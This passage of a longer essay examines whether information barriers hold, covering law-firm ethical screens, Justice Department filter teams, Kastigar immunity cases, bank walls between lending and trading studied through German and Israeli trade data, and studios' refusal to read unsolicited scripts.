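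Laddie did not think that a barrier had to exist before the problem arose. He read Lord Millett as saying only that barriers an institution is used to are more likely to work. But Laddie also refused to make the investors describe how a leak might happen, since nobody can predict how people will make mistakes. The merger could go ahead if the three remaining members of the investors' accounting team worked in different premises from everyone involved on the other side and had no professional contact with them until the lawsuits ended. Laddie did not restrict social contact because he considered the risk there "fanciful". This seems optimistic, since the order kept these people apart at work because they might let something slip, and they could do that just as easily when they met socially.

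### What is known about breaches

The American Bar Association's governing body rejected a screening rule in 2002 and postponed a second attempt in 2008 by 192 votes to 191, according to *ABA's Screening Proposals* (Simon, 2008). In February 2009 it adopted the rule by 226 to 191. The main evidence about leaks came from Mary Robinson, the former chief disciplinary officer for lawyers in Illinois, which had permitted screens since 1990. Her office received 93,000 complaints about lawyers over fifteen years, and none alleged a breach of a screen, according to the ABA's *Materials on House Report 109*.

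The 93,000 complaints do not establish a leak rate, because they covered every kind of grievance about a lawyer and the ABA's summary does not give the number of screens. Suppose, for illustration, that Illinois firms set up 2,000 screens in those years and 5 percent leaked, for a total of 100 leaks. If a former client had a 1 percent chance of discovering each leak and complaining about it, there would be one complaint on average, and a 37 percent chance of none. If clients discovered and reported half of the leaks, the chance of no complaints would be practically zero. The Illinois record is therefore good evidence against leaks that are both common and easy to see, but weak evidence against leaks that former clients cannot see.

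Lawrence Fox, a Philadelphia lawyer who opposed the rule, said in the debate that no one had reported violations "because they all take place behind a black curtain", and insisted that the client can't know (*ABA House OKs Lateral Lawyer Ethics Rule Change*, ABA Journal). Robert Sall, a California ethics specialist interviewed in *Lawyers-Errant* (Baporia, 2009), doubted that the new notices would help much. A former client who suspects a breach cannot easily find out the facts, because the firm will not hand over its privileged communications.

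Supporters drew the opposite conclusion. *Follow the Middle Road*, the ABA Journal article, treated the lack of complaints and the rarity of legal challenges as proof that lawyers respect their duties to former clients. The rarity of legal challenges is somewhat better evidence than the lack of complaints, because a client who suspects a leak during a lawsuit has more to gain from asking the judge to remove the other firm than from writing to a disciplinary office. But both kinds of evidence miss leaks that clients never suspect.

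The critics' argument also has a weakness, because no disciplinary record could count against it. Better evidence would have to come from inside the firms, such as an anonymous survey asking lawyers whether they had ever learned something a screen was meant to keep from them. Nobody appears to have published one. Lee and colleagues were able to use trading data to look for leaks between a bank's dealers and its funds, but a conversation about litigation strategy usually leaves no comparable trace.

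Court decisions do not settle whether screens hold, because a judge asked to remove a firm from a case usually rules on the risk of a leak. Minkoff and colleagues describe two cases in which the court ruled without needing to find that the lawyer had disclosed anything. In *Cheng v. GAF*, a federal appeals court in New York doubted that a relatively small firm could isolate a new hire who had come from the plaintiff's side. In *Kassis v. Teachers' Insurance*, New York's highest court refused to rely on a screen because the lawyer, although only an associate, had handled depositions and discovery conferences in the same litigation.

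Courts treat late screens the same way. In *LaSalle National Bank v. County of Lake* (1983), a former county lawyer joined a Chicago firm in February 1981, but the firm set up no screen until August, after the county asked the court to disqualify it. The lawyer swore that no information had passed. The appeals court upheld the disqualification because for six months the firm had no procedure to stop information from passing, even by accident. Counting such cases would show how often firms fail to satisfy a judge, but not how often screens fail, since some of these screens may have worked perfectly.

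### Filter teams

Prosecutors have a related problem when agents seize a suspect's phone or search a lawyer's office. Some of what they find will be confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, or a lawyer's preparations for a case. This material is privileged, which means prosecutors are generally not entitled to read it. The US Department of Justice often has a filter team (or taint team) sort what was seized first. Its members are government lawyers and agents who do not otherwise work on the investigation. They hold back what they think is privileged and pass the rest to the prosecutors.

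*In Re: Grand Jury Subpoenas* (Boggs, 2006), a decision of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, explains what can go wrong. Investigators wanted a car-parts company's records, which might include privileged documents belonging to its former owner, Larry Winget. The government proposed a filter team with at least one prosecutor from the office running the investigation. The team would return clearly privileged documents, with copies to Winget, and send doubtful ones to a judge. It would pass whatever it considered clearly unprivileged straight to the investigators and the grand jury, without giving Winget a chance to object.

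Under this procedure, Winget gets a copy of any document the team wrongly holds back, and the investigators lose some evidence. But if the team wrongly releases a privileged document to the investigators, nobody who would want to object sees the decision. Boggs could find no check on this second kind of mistake, and added that the team's members, as government employees, also have an interest in the investigation succeeding.

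Nothing had leaked in Winget's case, since nobody on either side had yet seen the documents. But Boggs cited a leak in the prosecution of Manuel Noriega, the former ruler of Panama. The filter team in that case had passed tapes of lawyer-client conversations to members of the investigating team.

The Sixth Circuit replaced the filter team with a court-appointed special master, who would search the documents for the names of Winget's lawyers and law firms and give Winget's side any that contained them. Winget's lawyers would then list each document they wanted to withhold and explain why, so that the government could challenge the claim. Under this procedure, someone with a reason to object sees most of the decisions. But a privileged document that mentions none of the names searched for would go to the grand jury without any of Winget's lawyers reading it.

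Other courts have been more accepting, particularly when the government already holds the material. WilmerHale's *Privilege Standing Committee Update* describes one that approved a filter team while admitting that the team would probably make mistakes. According to Steptoe's *DOJ Taint Teams Pose Privilege Risks For Defendants*, the Justice Department's manuals do not require prosecutors to let the defence see what a filter team has cleared before prosecutors use it. The department's Fraud Section has a special unit for these reviews, according to the law firm BCLP. Its specialists may make fewer mistakes, but it is just as hard for the defence to see when they release something by mistake.

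For a long time courts did little to police filter teams, but Ballard Spahr (2022) describes a 2019 Fourth Circuit decision as a sweeping ruling on their use. In that case, federal agents had searched a Baltimore law firm because they suspected one of its lawyers of obstructing an investigation into a client. They copied the lawyer's entire email account, about 52,000 messages, of which only 116 were to or from the client or contained the client's surname (King and Rushing, 2019, *In re: Search Warrant Issued June 13, 2019*). Many of the others were privileged messages about the firm's other clients, some of whom the same US Attorney's Office was investigating or prosecuting.

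The government had kept the two groups apart in the usual way, with the filter team's prosecutors in the Greenbelt office and the case prosecutors in Baltimore. A district judge thought this was enough, partly because prosecutors rarely breach their ethical duties. The appeals court disagreed. It did not need to find that anything had reached the case prosecutors, because the filter team was also made up of federal prosecutors and agents. When they read a privileged email about another client, they did so as part of a government that might have an interest in that client, and no court could undo that. By the time the files went to a magistrate judge in July, the filter team had already reviewed most of them.

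The people who check material for a barrier can leak it. The monitor in a clean room also reads both sides' documents, but is not supposed to build anything. Members of a filter team, by contrast, go back to investigating other people, possibly including the clients whose letters they have just read.

In a more recent case, investigators did not use a barrier. In September 2025, an FBI agent searched data from the devices of Daniel Richman, a law professor who had briefly represented James Comey, the former FBI director. William Fitzpatrick, a magistrate judge, later found that investigators seemed to have taken no precautions against collecting privileged messages, and that the investigating agents soon began handling some, according to Lawfare. The only agent who testified to the grand jury had acknowledged inadvertently seeing sensitive material. Fitzpatrick called the decision to let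 him testify "highly irregular", the ABA Journal reported. The government replied that the judge might have misinterpreted some facts, according to CBS News.

By then the government had asked for a filter team of its own lawyers, but the trial judge had refused and given the review to Fitzpatrick instead (Foretek, 2025, *Comey Wins Bid For Judge Oversight In Privilege Dispute*). A filter team set up at that stage could have limited further exposure, but the agent would still have known what he had read. Another judge dismissed the indictment in November 2025 on a different ground, that the prosecutor who obtained it had been unlawfully appointed.

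These cases show only that privileged tapes got past at least one filter team and that privileged email reached government employees serving on another. Nobody outside the Justice Department knows how many reviews filter teams have carried out, and the department may not know how many documents they wrongly released, so the leak rate is unknown.

### When the prosecution has to prove the barrier held

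Prosecutors have another reason to be careful. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion, the government conceded that a leak of privileged material could lead to a hearing like those that follow compelled testimony, where the prosecution has to show where its evidence came from.

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets people refuse to answer questions that would incriminate them. The government can override a refusal by granting immunity, which means promising not to use the answers, or anything it learns from them, against the witness. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that this promise is enough to compel testimony. The government may still prosecute the witness, but it has to prove that its evidence comes from "a legitimate source wholly independent of the compelled testimony". The defendant does not have to prove that the testimony was used, which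 makes sense because only the prosecutors know how they got each piece of evidence.

Prosecutors usually meet this burden by recording their evidence before the witness testifies. They can seal a file of documents and interview notes and deposit it with a court. Evidence already in the file did not come from the testimony. For any other evidence, prosecutors have to explain how they found it and show that no one involved knew what the witness had said.

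Oliver North's prosecutors tried to avoid exposure to the testimony he gave Congress under immunity. North, a National Security Council staff member, was a central figure in the Iran-Contra affair, in which American officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the money to support rebels in Nicaragua. Congress questioned him on national television in July 1987. The independent prosecutor, Lawrence Walsh, had sealed evidence beforehand, and his staff avoided the broadcasts and newspaper reports about them. A jury convicted North on three counts in 1989.

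Many of the prosecution's witnesses had watched North testify, and some had studied his testimony to prepare their own. In *United States v. North* (1990), a federal appeals court set the convictions aside. It held that the government uses compelled testimony if a prosecution witness draws on it to refresh a memory or organise an account, even when the prosecutors know nothing of what was said. The court told the trial judge to check the evidence for such use witness by witness, and line by line if necessary. At a hearing in 1991, Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser, said that North's testimony had coloured his own, and Walsh then dropped the case.

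The prosecutors' barrier may well have held. North's compelled testimony reached the trial through witnesses whom Walsh did not control and who had ordinary reasons to watch it on television. They could not simply leave out what they had heard, because someone who attended a meeting in 1985 and heard North describe it in 1987 may not be able to say which details come from the meeting. A drawback of the court's rule is that a friend of the defendant could deliberately study the compelled testimony to become useless as a prosecution witness.

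*United States v. Allen* (2017) was a similar failure on a smaller scale. Anthony Allen and Anthony Conti had worked at Rabobank in London, and British regulators compelled them to answer questions about the manipulation of LIBOR, an interest rate that banks used as a benchmark. The regulators then gave transcripts of the two men's answers to Paul Robson, a former colleague who was also under investigation, and Robson read them closely and made notes. The US Justice Department had tried to keep the compelled answers away from its own staff, but Robson later cooperated with the department and became an important witness against Allen and Conti. A jury convicted them both.

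The trial judge accepted that Robson was describing his own experience, but the appeals court did not think the government had proved it. When a witness has studied compelled testimony, the prosecution has to show that it did not shape, alter or affect his evidence, and the witness's bare denial is not enough. The account Robson gave British regulators before he read the transcripts also differed in important ways from his later one. An FBI agent had passed information from Robson to the grand jury, so the court threw out the indictment as well as the convictions.

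Nobody established how much of Robson's evidence came from the transcripts, and he might have said most of the same things without them. The court overturned the convictions because the government had to prove that his evidence was independent of the transcripts and could not. If Allen and Conti had instead had to prove that it wasn't, as a former client in practice has to prove that a screen has leaked, they might have lost on the same facts. A developer who wants other people to rely on a claim that a model never learned something also has to deal with this uncertainty.

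Court reversals under *Kastigar* are therefore a poor count of leaks, though for the opposite reason to the Illinois complaints, because they include cases in which the exposure may have changed nothing. They do show that an institution can guard its own staff carefully and still receive the information from someone it never thought to guard, such as a witness who has read a transcript. In *Allen*, the most useful evidence about this was Robson's earlier statement, because the court could compare his later testimony with it.

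## Do the walls inside banks hold?

When Lord Millett rejected KPMG's improvised barrier, he contrasted it with the permanent ones inside financial firms. A company that wants a loan from a large bank tells it how much cash the company has left, whether it will miss its profit forecast and which rival it hopes to buy. Other employees of the bank publish research on that company, manage funds that hold its shares, or trade the shares with the bank's own money (proprietary trading). Lending and deal-making form the bank's private side, and trading and research form its public side.

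*Know Your Customer* (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, 2023) explains that in the European Union, a bank may trade a borrower's shares while its loan officers hold inside information about the borrower, provided that effective internal arrangements keep this information from the traders. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States banned banks with insured deposits from proprietary trading, except to make markets for customers. The EU considered a similar ban but chose to rely on information barriers instead.

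According to Lee and colleagues, typical walls include separate entrances, soundproof partitions and recorded communications. A compliance group, often called the control room, also keeps lists of companies. CertFuel's *Information Barriers and Watch / Restricted Lists*, a guide for people taking industry exams, describes the two main kinds. A watch list is secret, and compliance staff use it to check for odd trading in a company's shares while the bank works on a deal. A restricted list goes to every desk and blocks or limits trading. It is effective, but traders can infer from a sudden ban that something is happening at the company.

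In 2012 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US markets regulator, reported on the walls at 19 brokerage firms. According to the summary in *Good Walls, Better Compliance* (Pinedo, 2012), people on the two sides talked informally and kept no record. Deal teams were sometimes slow to tell the control room about a transaction, so nobody watched the shares in the meantime. None of the firms could detect a confidentiality agreement that an employee had made by email or orally without telling the control room.

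Recording every call would not catch everything either. *Turning a blind eye* (2020), an ethnography of investment banks in New York, describes employees who get around the wall through unspoken exchanges that are not illegal in themselves. Inspections and interviews can reveal these habits, but not how much information gets through.

### Finding a leak that nobody reports

A trader can profit from a tip only by trading, and trades leave records. The records do not show why the trader bought or sold. But if traders at a company's main lender regularly buy before good news and sell before bad news, and traders at other banks do not, something about the lender must explain the difference. The explanation could be a leak from the loan officers, but it could also be expertise. A bank that lends to many carmakers may employ people who understand the car industry well enough to profit from carmakers'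 shares without a tip.

Haselmann and colleagues, who last revised their paper in July 2026, had unusually good data for separating leaks from expertise. The German central bank records who lends to whom, and Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, collected every trade by every bank with a German licence. Nobody had linked the two sets of records for supervision before, and neither agency could have seen the pattern in its own data alone. The study covers 47 banks and 618 listed companies from 2012 to 2017, with about 168 million trades around 39,994 corporate events, such as profit announcements and takeovers. A bank counted as a company's main lender if it was the company's largest lender or provided at least a quarter of its loans.

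For each event, the researchers took the shares a bank bought in the preceding two weeks and subtracted those it sold. They compared the main lender's net purchases with those of other banks before the same event, and with its own net purchases of shares in other companies in the same industry.

Haselmann and colleagues found that lenders had a larger trading advantage over other banks before surprises, such as a profit warning or a special dividend, than before scheduled announcements. Expertise should produce the opposite pattern, because analysts can prepare for scheduled announcements. The researchers measured the advantage as how much more lenders' net purchases rose before good news than before bad news, relative to other banks' purchases. It was 0.03 basis points of the company's shares across all events, 0.20 for unscheduled ones, and 0.31 for unscheduled events that moved the price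 by more than 2 percent. A basis point is one ten-thousandth, so 0.31 is about three shares in every 100,000.

The direction of the trades is easier to interpret than their size. Before these larger surprises, banks without a lending relationship traded in the right direction 49.7 percent of the time, no better than chance. A lending relationship raised the probability by 9.2 percentage points. If traders with inside information are always right and traders without it are right half the time, the information would have to reach the traders in about 18 percent of the cases in which the lender traded to explain that increase. This is only a rough guide to the leak rate, because the loan officers presumably didn't know about many of the events in advance. If so, a larger share of the secrets they did have must have reached the traders.

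Lenders also profited from these trades, earning roughly €400,000 more per quarter on each borrower's shares than on other shares, where their proprietary trading lost a little on average. A stricter comparison is between the same bank's trades in the same company's shares with and without a lending relationship. That difference is about €800,000, but the estimate is not statistically significant at the usual level.

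### What happens when the lending ends

When a lending relationship ends, the bank stops receiving the borrower's confidential reports but should keep its knowledge of the industry. The researchers therefore followed the same pairs of banks and companies over time. Before large unscheduled events, the effect was 0.27 basis points while the bank was a main lender and 0.03 after the relationship ended.

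They conclude that the advantage vanished, but the second figure has a standard error of about 0.12, so the true effect after the relationship ended could be nearly as large as during it. The estimate that also includes the years before the relationship began is more helpful. It is slightly below zero, and the upper end of its confidence interval is about 0.17.

A test with two companies is more convincing. Suppose a bank lends to a company that is about to buy another firm, to which the bank does not lend. If traders learn of the deal from the loan officers, they should do well in the other firm's shares before the deal is announced but not before the firm's other news. Haselmann and colleagues looked for banks that bought before good news and sold afterwards, or did the reverse around bad news. For news involving both companies, the borrower's bank was about 20 percentage points more likely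 to do this, and for the other firm's remaining news it had no advantage. Only 742 observations involved joint news, so the 20 points could be as low as 5 or as high as 35. Still, it is hard to think of expertise that would help a trader predict a firm's news only when it also involved one of the bank's borrowers.

Evidence from new loans supports the same conclusion. A bank usually collects fresh information from a company before lending it more money. In the quarter after a substantial new loan, the effect was about three times as large as in other quarters for the same bank and borrower.

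### People who have to see both sides

Some people in a bank have to know about both its loans and its trades. If a company is in trouble, the bank could lose money on both its loan to the company and its shares in it, so banking rules require a central risk department that adds up these exposures. This department is above the wall, as are some senior executives. Proskauer's *Information Barriers at Broker Dealers*, another summary of the SEC staff's 2012 report, also lists technology, operations and credit staff as serving both sides. Pinedo adds that executives above the wall received inside information without any monitoring or restrictions, even though some of them managed trading businesses.

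A risk manager can pass on inside information without telling anyone what it is. Suppose a trader has bet that a borrower's shares will fall, and the risk department learns from the lending side that another company is about to buy the borrower at a high price. The bank now faces a loss, so the risk manager lowers the trader's limit for that share. The trader has to buy shares to close the bet, and may guess that good news is coming. The monitor of a clean room poses a similar problem, but can send back a document without explaining why, whereas a risk manager has to change what the trader does.

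If this happens often, lenders should mostly trade to get out of positions that the coming news would hurt. Haselmann and colleagues worked out what each bank held 15 days before an event. Ahead of good news, lenders that had bet against a borrower bought 0.81 basis points more of its shares than other banks did. The difference was 0.16 for lenders that already owned shares and 0.04 for those with no position. Ahead of bad news, lenders that owned shares sold 0.25 basis points more than other banks did, and the remaining lenders did not trade clearly differently from other banks.

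The researchers say this does not prove that the risk department passed on the information. A trader who heard the news directly from a loan officer would also start by closing a losing position. Lower limits also cannot explain why banks that already owned a borrower's shares bought more before good news. Risk management could account for part of the pattern, but probably not all of it.

The way banks traded also suggests that some of the leaks were deliberate. Lenders built up their well-timed positions through many small trades, and switched to this style for a company's shares when they began lending to it. Their advantage disappeared before events that moved the price by more than 10 percent, and nearly all the insider-trading prosecutions that BaFin described in those years concerned events of that size. These patterns could have innocent explanations, since splitting a large order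 can get a better price, and companies may guard their biggest news more carefully, even from their banks. But other traders seem to have been suspicious too. In private deals, where each side knows who the other is, lenders got worse prices for their borrowers' shares than on an exchange. The difference was more than a fifth of the usual gap between buying and selling prices.

### A wall with no measurable leak

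The study of the Israeli shekel looks at a different wall, between a bank's currency dealers and the investment funds in the same group. It focuses on exceptionally large trades because a dealer that makes one probably knows something valuable about where the currency is heading.

In a draft from December 2024, Lee and colleagues examined 20 million shekel trades from January 2019 to March 2024. On days when a dealer made large trades, volume at the funds walled off from it did not differ measurably from volume at unrelated funds, while volume at funds that were its regular clients rose by 0.76 standard deviations of daily volume. Funds in the same group have no wall between them. When one of them made a large trade, the others increased their volume by 1.80 standard deviations if they used different dealers and by 3.15 if their dealers overlapped.

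The clients' response shows that dealers had information worth passing on and that some of it reached other firms. The funds without a wall also responded, so firms in the same group evidently share information when they are free to, and the wall probably makes a difference.

Even the 1.80 figure may overstate how much a dealer and a fund would share without a wall. Lee and colleagues accept that common sources of information can inflate the measure, as the larger response among funds with overlapping dealers suggests. Two funds in one group may also have the same research team, and if both follow its advice, they can make similar trades without sharing information with each other.

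The finding of no leak is also imprecise. For the walled-off funds, the analysis rules out only average increases above 0.53 standard deviations. It can't rule out the 0.38 increase that would have resulted if half of the large trades had led to a leak as big as the clients' response. For leaks in the other direction, from funds to their group's dealers, the limit is 0.082, a little under half of the 0.182 increase in volume among dealers that regularly traded with the fund.

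The banks had little reason to disguise these trades. They report them to the Bank of Israel, but the walls are enforced by foreign regulators rather than Israeli ones. The main enforcer is the SEC, since every banking group in the data is active in the United States. The dealers also appear to avoid trading with their affiliated funds. By the paper's count, such trades totaled $5.51 in just over five years.

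### Did enforcement make the difference?

Most earlier research agrees with the German study. Haselmann and colleagues review studies which found that mutual funds did well in the shares of companies that borrowed from a bank affiliated with the fund, that institutions that took part in a loan traded profitably around changes to its terms, and that hedge funds that took part in a loan bet against the borrower before the loan became public. The last two findings concern outside investors who received information as lenders, so they are better evidence about the investors' own walls than about the bank's.

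Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012) are the main exception. They studied investment banks that were advising on takeovers and other deals, and found little sign that the banks' clients or market-making desks traded on what the advisers knew. They also argued that studies based on funds' quarterly reports were unreliable. A quarterly report shows that a fund owned more shares in March than in December, but not whether it bought them before or after an announcement in February. This criticism is fair for much of the older work but does not apply to the German study, which has the date and time of every trade.

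One proposed explanation for the differing results is that US regulators began penalizing weak walls in 2018, whereas before they had punished the misuse of information. The dates fit well. The German data end in 2017, the latest data in the older studies that Lee and colleagues cite are from 2013, and the shekel data begin in 2019. A bank that expects a fine for a weak wall, even if nobody can prove that information crossed it, has a strong reason to build a better one.

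But regulators were punishing weak walls long before 2018. The SEC (2006) fined Morgan Stanley $10 million for failing to maintain and enforce its controls, without alleging that anyone had misused inside information. For several years the bank had not checked daily trading in the shares of about 3,000 companies that it had put on its watch list for that purpose. Shearman & Sterling's *OCIE Staff Publishes Summary Report* (2012) also mentions significant cases and substantial fines in the preceding years. Enforcement may still have become stricter in 2018. Morgan Stanley's lapses lasted for years, which suggests that earlier enforcement was weak.

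Some walls remained unreliable after 2018. The SEC accused Virtu, a large American trading firm, of misleading customers about the barriers that protected their data, according to the SEC's *Virtu Financial Inc. and Virtu Americas LLC* (2023). It alleged that "virtually all employees" of one subsidiary could look up customers' names and trades, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virtu to Pay $2.5 Million in SEC’s Client Trade Data Case* (2025). The alleged gap lasted from January 2018 to April 2019, and staff could get in with a shared password, according to *Virtu, a large market maker, to pay $2.5 million SEC fine*. The SEC also said the firm had not tracked who opened the data and so could not determine whether its own traders had used them, Investment Executive reports. Virtu settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing.

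Morgan Stanley was in trouble again after 2018. It agreed to pay more than $249 million after the head of one of its desks disclosed confidential information about large share sales that clients were planning, according to TipRanks' *Morgan Stanley to pay more than 249m to settle SEC fraud charges*. The information went to outside investors, and a wall inside a banking group does nothing to stop that kind of leak. The case fits the shekel results, in which clients learned things that the dealers' own affiliates apparently did not.

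Besides enforcement, the two main studies differ in how long the information stays valuable. News of a takeover can stay valuable for weeks, and the German banks began building positions as much as four weeks before an event. Lee and colleagues expect a dealer's advantage in the currency market to last a few days at most, which leaves less time for a remark to reach someone who can use it. The shorter time cannot be the whole explanation, because clients and funds without a wall did react in time.

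The structure of the banks may matter more. A German bank's loans and proprietary trades both put its own money at risk, so its risk department has to manage both. A fund mostly invests other people's money, so the bank presumably has less reason to adjust the fund's positions when a dealer learns something. If part of the leak at the German banks does occur through risk management, the wall in the shekel study may hold partly because fewer people need information from both sides.

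The shekel test could also miss the better-directed trades that the German study mainly found. It looks for a rise in trading volume, so it would not detect a fund that used a tip to buy instead of sell without trading more than usual. A later version of the shekel study also compares profits, which should catch some of these cases, and still finds no sharing between dealers and their funds.

Stricter American enforcement is therefore a plausible reason why the shekel wall appears to hold, but nobody has isolated its effect. Griffin and colleagues found little leakage years before 2018, so a wall can apparently work without the stricter enforcement. Germany also tightened its rules during the German study period, with a law that made banks with very large trading operations move proprietary trading into a separate subsidiary. The pattern of well-timed trades was similar before and after the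 law, but the law had many exceptions and kept risk management central.

A better test would apply the German method to trades since 2018. If walls hold because of American enforcement, the lenders' advantage should have shrunk much more at banks with large businesses in the United States than at German banks that the SEC has little power to fine.

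## Do manuscript-submission policies keep knowledge out?

Many film studios, producers and publishers routinely refuse to read unsolicited work, and some return it unopened. Even so, someone inside often reads a little of it, and similar ideas reach the company by other routes. This should be the simplest information barrier to run, because nobody inside needs to know the protected material, whereas a bank has to learn some of a company's secrets to lend to it.

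Academic journals and conferences often attempt something harder than studios do, because their reviewers have to read a manuscript closely without learning who wrote it. Researchers have measured how often this fails, but apparently nobody has done the same for studios.

### Why studios refuse to read

Hardly anyone witnesses copying, so courts usually infer it. A writer who sues a studio tries to show that the filmmakers had access to the script and that the film resembles it. A studio can't prevent chance resemblances, but it can try to keep its filmmakers from seeing the script. Greenberg Glusker's *Q&A*, a column by an entertainment law firm, explains that a script can cause trouble even if someone at the studio read it and immediately threw it away, because its writer may turn up three years later with enough of a claim to disrupt a film's release. The column adds that studios also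 refuse unsolicited scripts because so many arrive. The firm itself received one every few days, although it doesn't produce films.

In California, a studio also has to worry about contracts. In November 1949, Victor Desny telephoned the director Billy Wilder's office at Paramount and told Wilder's secretary his idea for a film based on Floyd Collins, who had died trapped in a cave in the 1920s. She said that Desny's 65-page story was too long for Wilder to read, so two days later he called back with a synopsis, which she took down in shorthand. By Desny's account, he said that anyone who used the story would have to pay, and she replied that "naturally" they would. Wilder later made *Ace in the Hole*, whose plot closely resembled both the synopsis and the real events.

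In *Desny v. Wilder* (1956), California's Supreme Court revived Desny's claim, which a trial judge had rejected without a trial. Justice Schauer accepted that ideas are generally free to use, and that someone who "blurts out his idea" before making a bargain can't demand payment afterwards. But a producer may make a contract by conduct if he knows that an idea is for sale, has a chance to refuse it, listens anyway and then uses it. This can apply to ideas that copyright does not protect, so a studio has to keep out ideas as well as wording. The court also treated Wilder as knowing what his secretary knew, much as one lawyer's knowledge is imputed to others at the same firm.

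The film also contained a fictional incident that appeared in Desny's synopsis and that he said he had made up. This is better evidence of copying than the cave or the rescue attempt, which Paramount's writers could have found in old newspapers. It is not conclusive, because two writers dramatising the same events may invent similar scenes. Schauer also wrote that a producer who is unwilling to pay "does not need to read manuscripts" that arrive on those terms.

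### One envelope

The strictest procedure for a production company that receives an unsolicited screenplay is to return it unopened. Booksquare, a blog whose anonymous author once worked as a temp for a Hollywood producer, describes this procedure. The temp's main duties were cutting radishes, taking the producer's shoes to the shoeshine man and returning unsolicited screenplays. The producer's legal protection therefore depended partly on a temporary employee who had received very few instructions.

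Many submissions are hard to recognise until someone opens them. Under Frankfurt Kurnit's *Guidelines for Unsolicited Material* (2019), a law firm's template, anyone who has opened a creative proposal should immediately put it back in its envelope and return it with a letter explaining the policy. By then the recipient has read enough to recognise it. With a full screenplay, that may mean only the title page, which does little harm. But if a cover letter gives the whole idea in one sentence, the recipient will have learned the idea before realising that the letter is a proposal.

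The company's reply includes a release, which the writer may sign before sending the script again. In Frankfurt Kurnit's version, the writer gives the company an unlimited right to use the material and waives any claim to payment. The writer also gives up the right to use it further, unless they later agree otherwise in writing. A release protects the company from lawsuits, but it is not an information barrier, because its purpose is to let someone read the script.

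AWA Studios refuses all unsolicited submissions to avoid disputes if it later publishes something similar. It also encourages aspiring writers and artists to post their work publicly, where it looks for new talent. An editor could therefore find online the same story that the company would have refused as a submission. The difference is mostly legal, since someone who posts a story publicly has not offered it to AWA on condition of payment and would find it hard to bring a claim like Desny's.

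### When something gets past the mail room

The songwriter John Jorgensen sent unsolicited recordings of his song "Long Lost Lover" to music companies. He later claimed that the writers of "My Heart Will Go On", the theme song of the film *Titanic*, and the writers of the country hit "Amazed" had copied it. Executives at BMG and Sony admitted receiving recordings from him.

In *Jorgensen v. Epic/Sony Records*, a federal appeals court held that "bare corporate receipt" of a work does not prove access (Straub, 2003). Proof requires some connection between the employee who received the work and the people accused of copying it. For example, the employee might supervise them, work in the same department or give them creative ideas.

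The BMG executive swore he had not given the CD to anyone and did not know the writers of "Amazed". Jorgensen had no evidence to the contrary, so he lost that part of the case. The Sony executive, Harvey Leeds, reviewed touring budgets. He said he had not listened to the tapes and assumed someone had thrown them away. But Jorgensen testified that Leeds and his assistants had repeatedly told him they had forwarded his tapes to the department that looks for new talent. Sony conceded that this department might occasionally have shown solicited material to writers affiliated with the company. The court revived the claim over the *Titanic* song so that the trial court could find out whether the song's writers had been affiliated with Sony at the time.

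An assistant may have said this only to get a persistent caller off the phone, but it was enough for the case to continue because Sony could counter it only with Leeds's uncertain memory. A log of returned parcels would have been much better evidence. Jorgensen hadn't kept a log either, which is partly why the court rejected his argument that he had sent the song to scores of other companies.

Disney had much better records when animator Buck Woodall claimed that *Moana* copied his story about a teenage surfer. Woodall had given his material to Jenny Marchick, a relative by marriage who was then an assistant at a production company on Disney's lot. Courthouse News' *Disney prevails in 'Moana' copyright trial* (2025) reports her testimony that she called Disney's animation studio, learned that it did not take outside pitches, and never gave anyone there the material. She did help Woodall meet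 an assistant at Disney's television animation business, who wasn't interested. The studio's policy therefore did not stop him from getting a meeting in another part of the company.

Disney handed over more than two million emails and other files, and its lawyer told the jury that none of them mentioned Woodall or his story. The jury decided in less than three hours that Disney had not had access to the story, so it did not have to compare the two works. A judge refused to order a new trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney Defeats Writer's Bid for a 'Moana' Copyright Trial Redo* (2025).

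A search of two million emails is better evidence than a policy, which shows only what employees were supposed to do. But the search would miss spoken conversations, and few small publishers could afford one. Woodall's conduct may also have influenced the verdict. He had forged Marchick's name on a confidentiality agreement, and in May 2026 a judge ordered one of his lawyers to pay more than $475,000 for recklessly pursuing claims that relied on it, according to Law360's *Buck G. Woodall v. The Walt Disney Company*.

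Refusing to read submissions is much less useful when the work is already public. In the Ninth Circuit's *Skidmore v. Zeppelin* (2020), the estate of the guitarist Randy Wolfe claimed that Led Zeppelin had taken the opening of "Stairway to Heaven" from his song "Taurus". The jury found that the band had access to "Taurus" but had not infringed its copyright, and the appeals court upheld the verdict.

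The court also abolished its inverse ratio rule, under which a plaintiff with strong evidence of access could show less similarity. It said the rule "defies logic", according to IPWatchdog's *Ninth Circuit Alters Its Approach to Assessing Copyright Infringement* (2020). According to Nixon Peabody (2020), the court worried that the rule favoured the owners of widely available works. With streaming, a plaintiff might establish access by "merely showing that the work is available on demand".

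The court had a good point that the amount of copying the law allows should not depend on how easily the defendant could have heard the song. But access still matters to whether any copying took place. Suppose a resemblance is 20 times as likely if a songwriter copied as if he did not. If he knew the earlier song well, the odds that he copied it might be 1 to 10 before anyone compares the two songs, and the resemblance would raise them to 2 to 1. If the song was one of millions on a streaming service, the odds might start at 1 to 10,000 and rise only to 1 to 500. Being able to find a work online is therefore very weak evidence that anyone learned from it.

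### How the lawsuits end

Steven Lowe, a Los Angeles lawyer who represents writers, examined copyright suits against studios and television networks in the two federal circuits that include New York and California. Every final decision in more than 50 cases between 1990 and 2010 favoured the defendants, according to a passage Gerritsen quotes in *Suing Hollywood*. Lowe's firm, Lowe & Associates, is slightly more cautious in its summary of the article, saying that the defendants won "virtually all" of about 50 cases.

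Lowe also co-wrote a 2013 brief for the California Society of Entertainment Lawyers that lists 33 cases from the Ninth Circuit, all of which the studios or networks won. In 29 of them, the judge ruled for the defendants on summary judgment, without a trial. Two more ended even earlier. Only two reached a jury verdict, and in one of those the jury sided with the writer but the judge overturned the verdict. The defendants in both jury cases had admitted having access to the writer's work. Two cases are too few to prove much, but they fit the brief's argument that Ninth Circuit courts use a test more favourable to writers when the defendant concedes access. If so, returning submissions unopened gives studios and networks a legal advantage.

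Scripts may have influenced some of the films despite these results. Judges mostly ruled that the two works did not share enough protected expression, and a studio could avoid sharing it by taking only the idea. The count also leaves out settlements, and a studio that found an incriminating email would have a strong reason to settle. Lowe concludes that the courts have left writers almost unprotected. Most of the claims may instead have been weak, and we can't tell from the count which explanation is right. We also don't know how many scripts the studios received.

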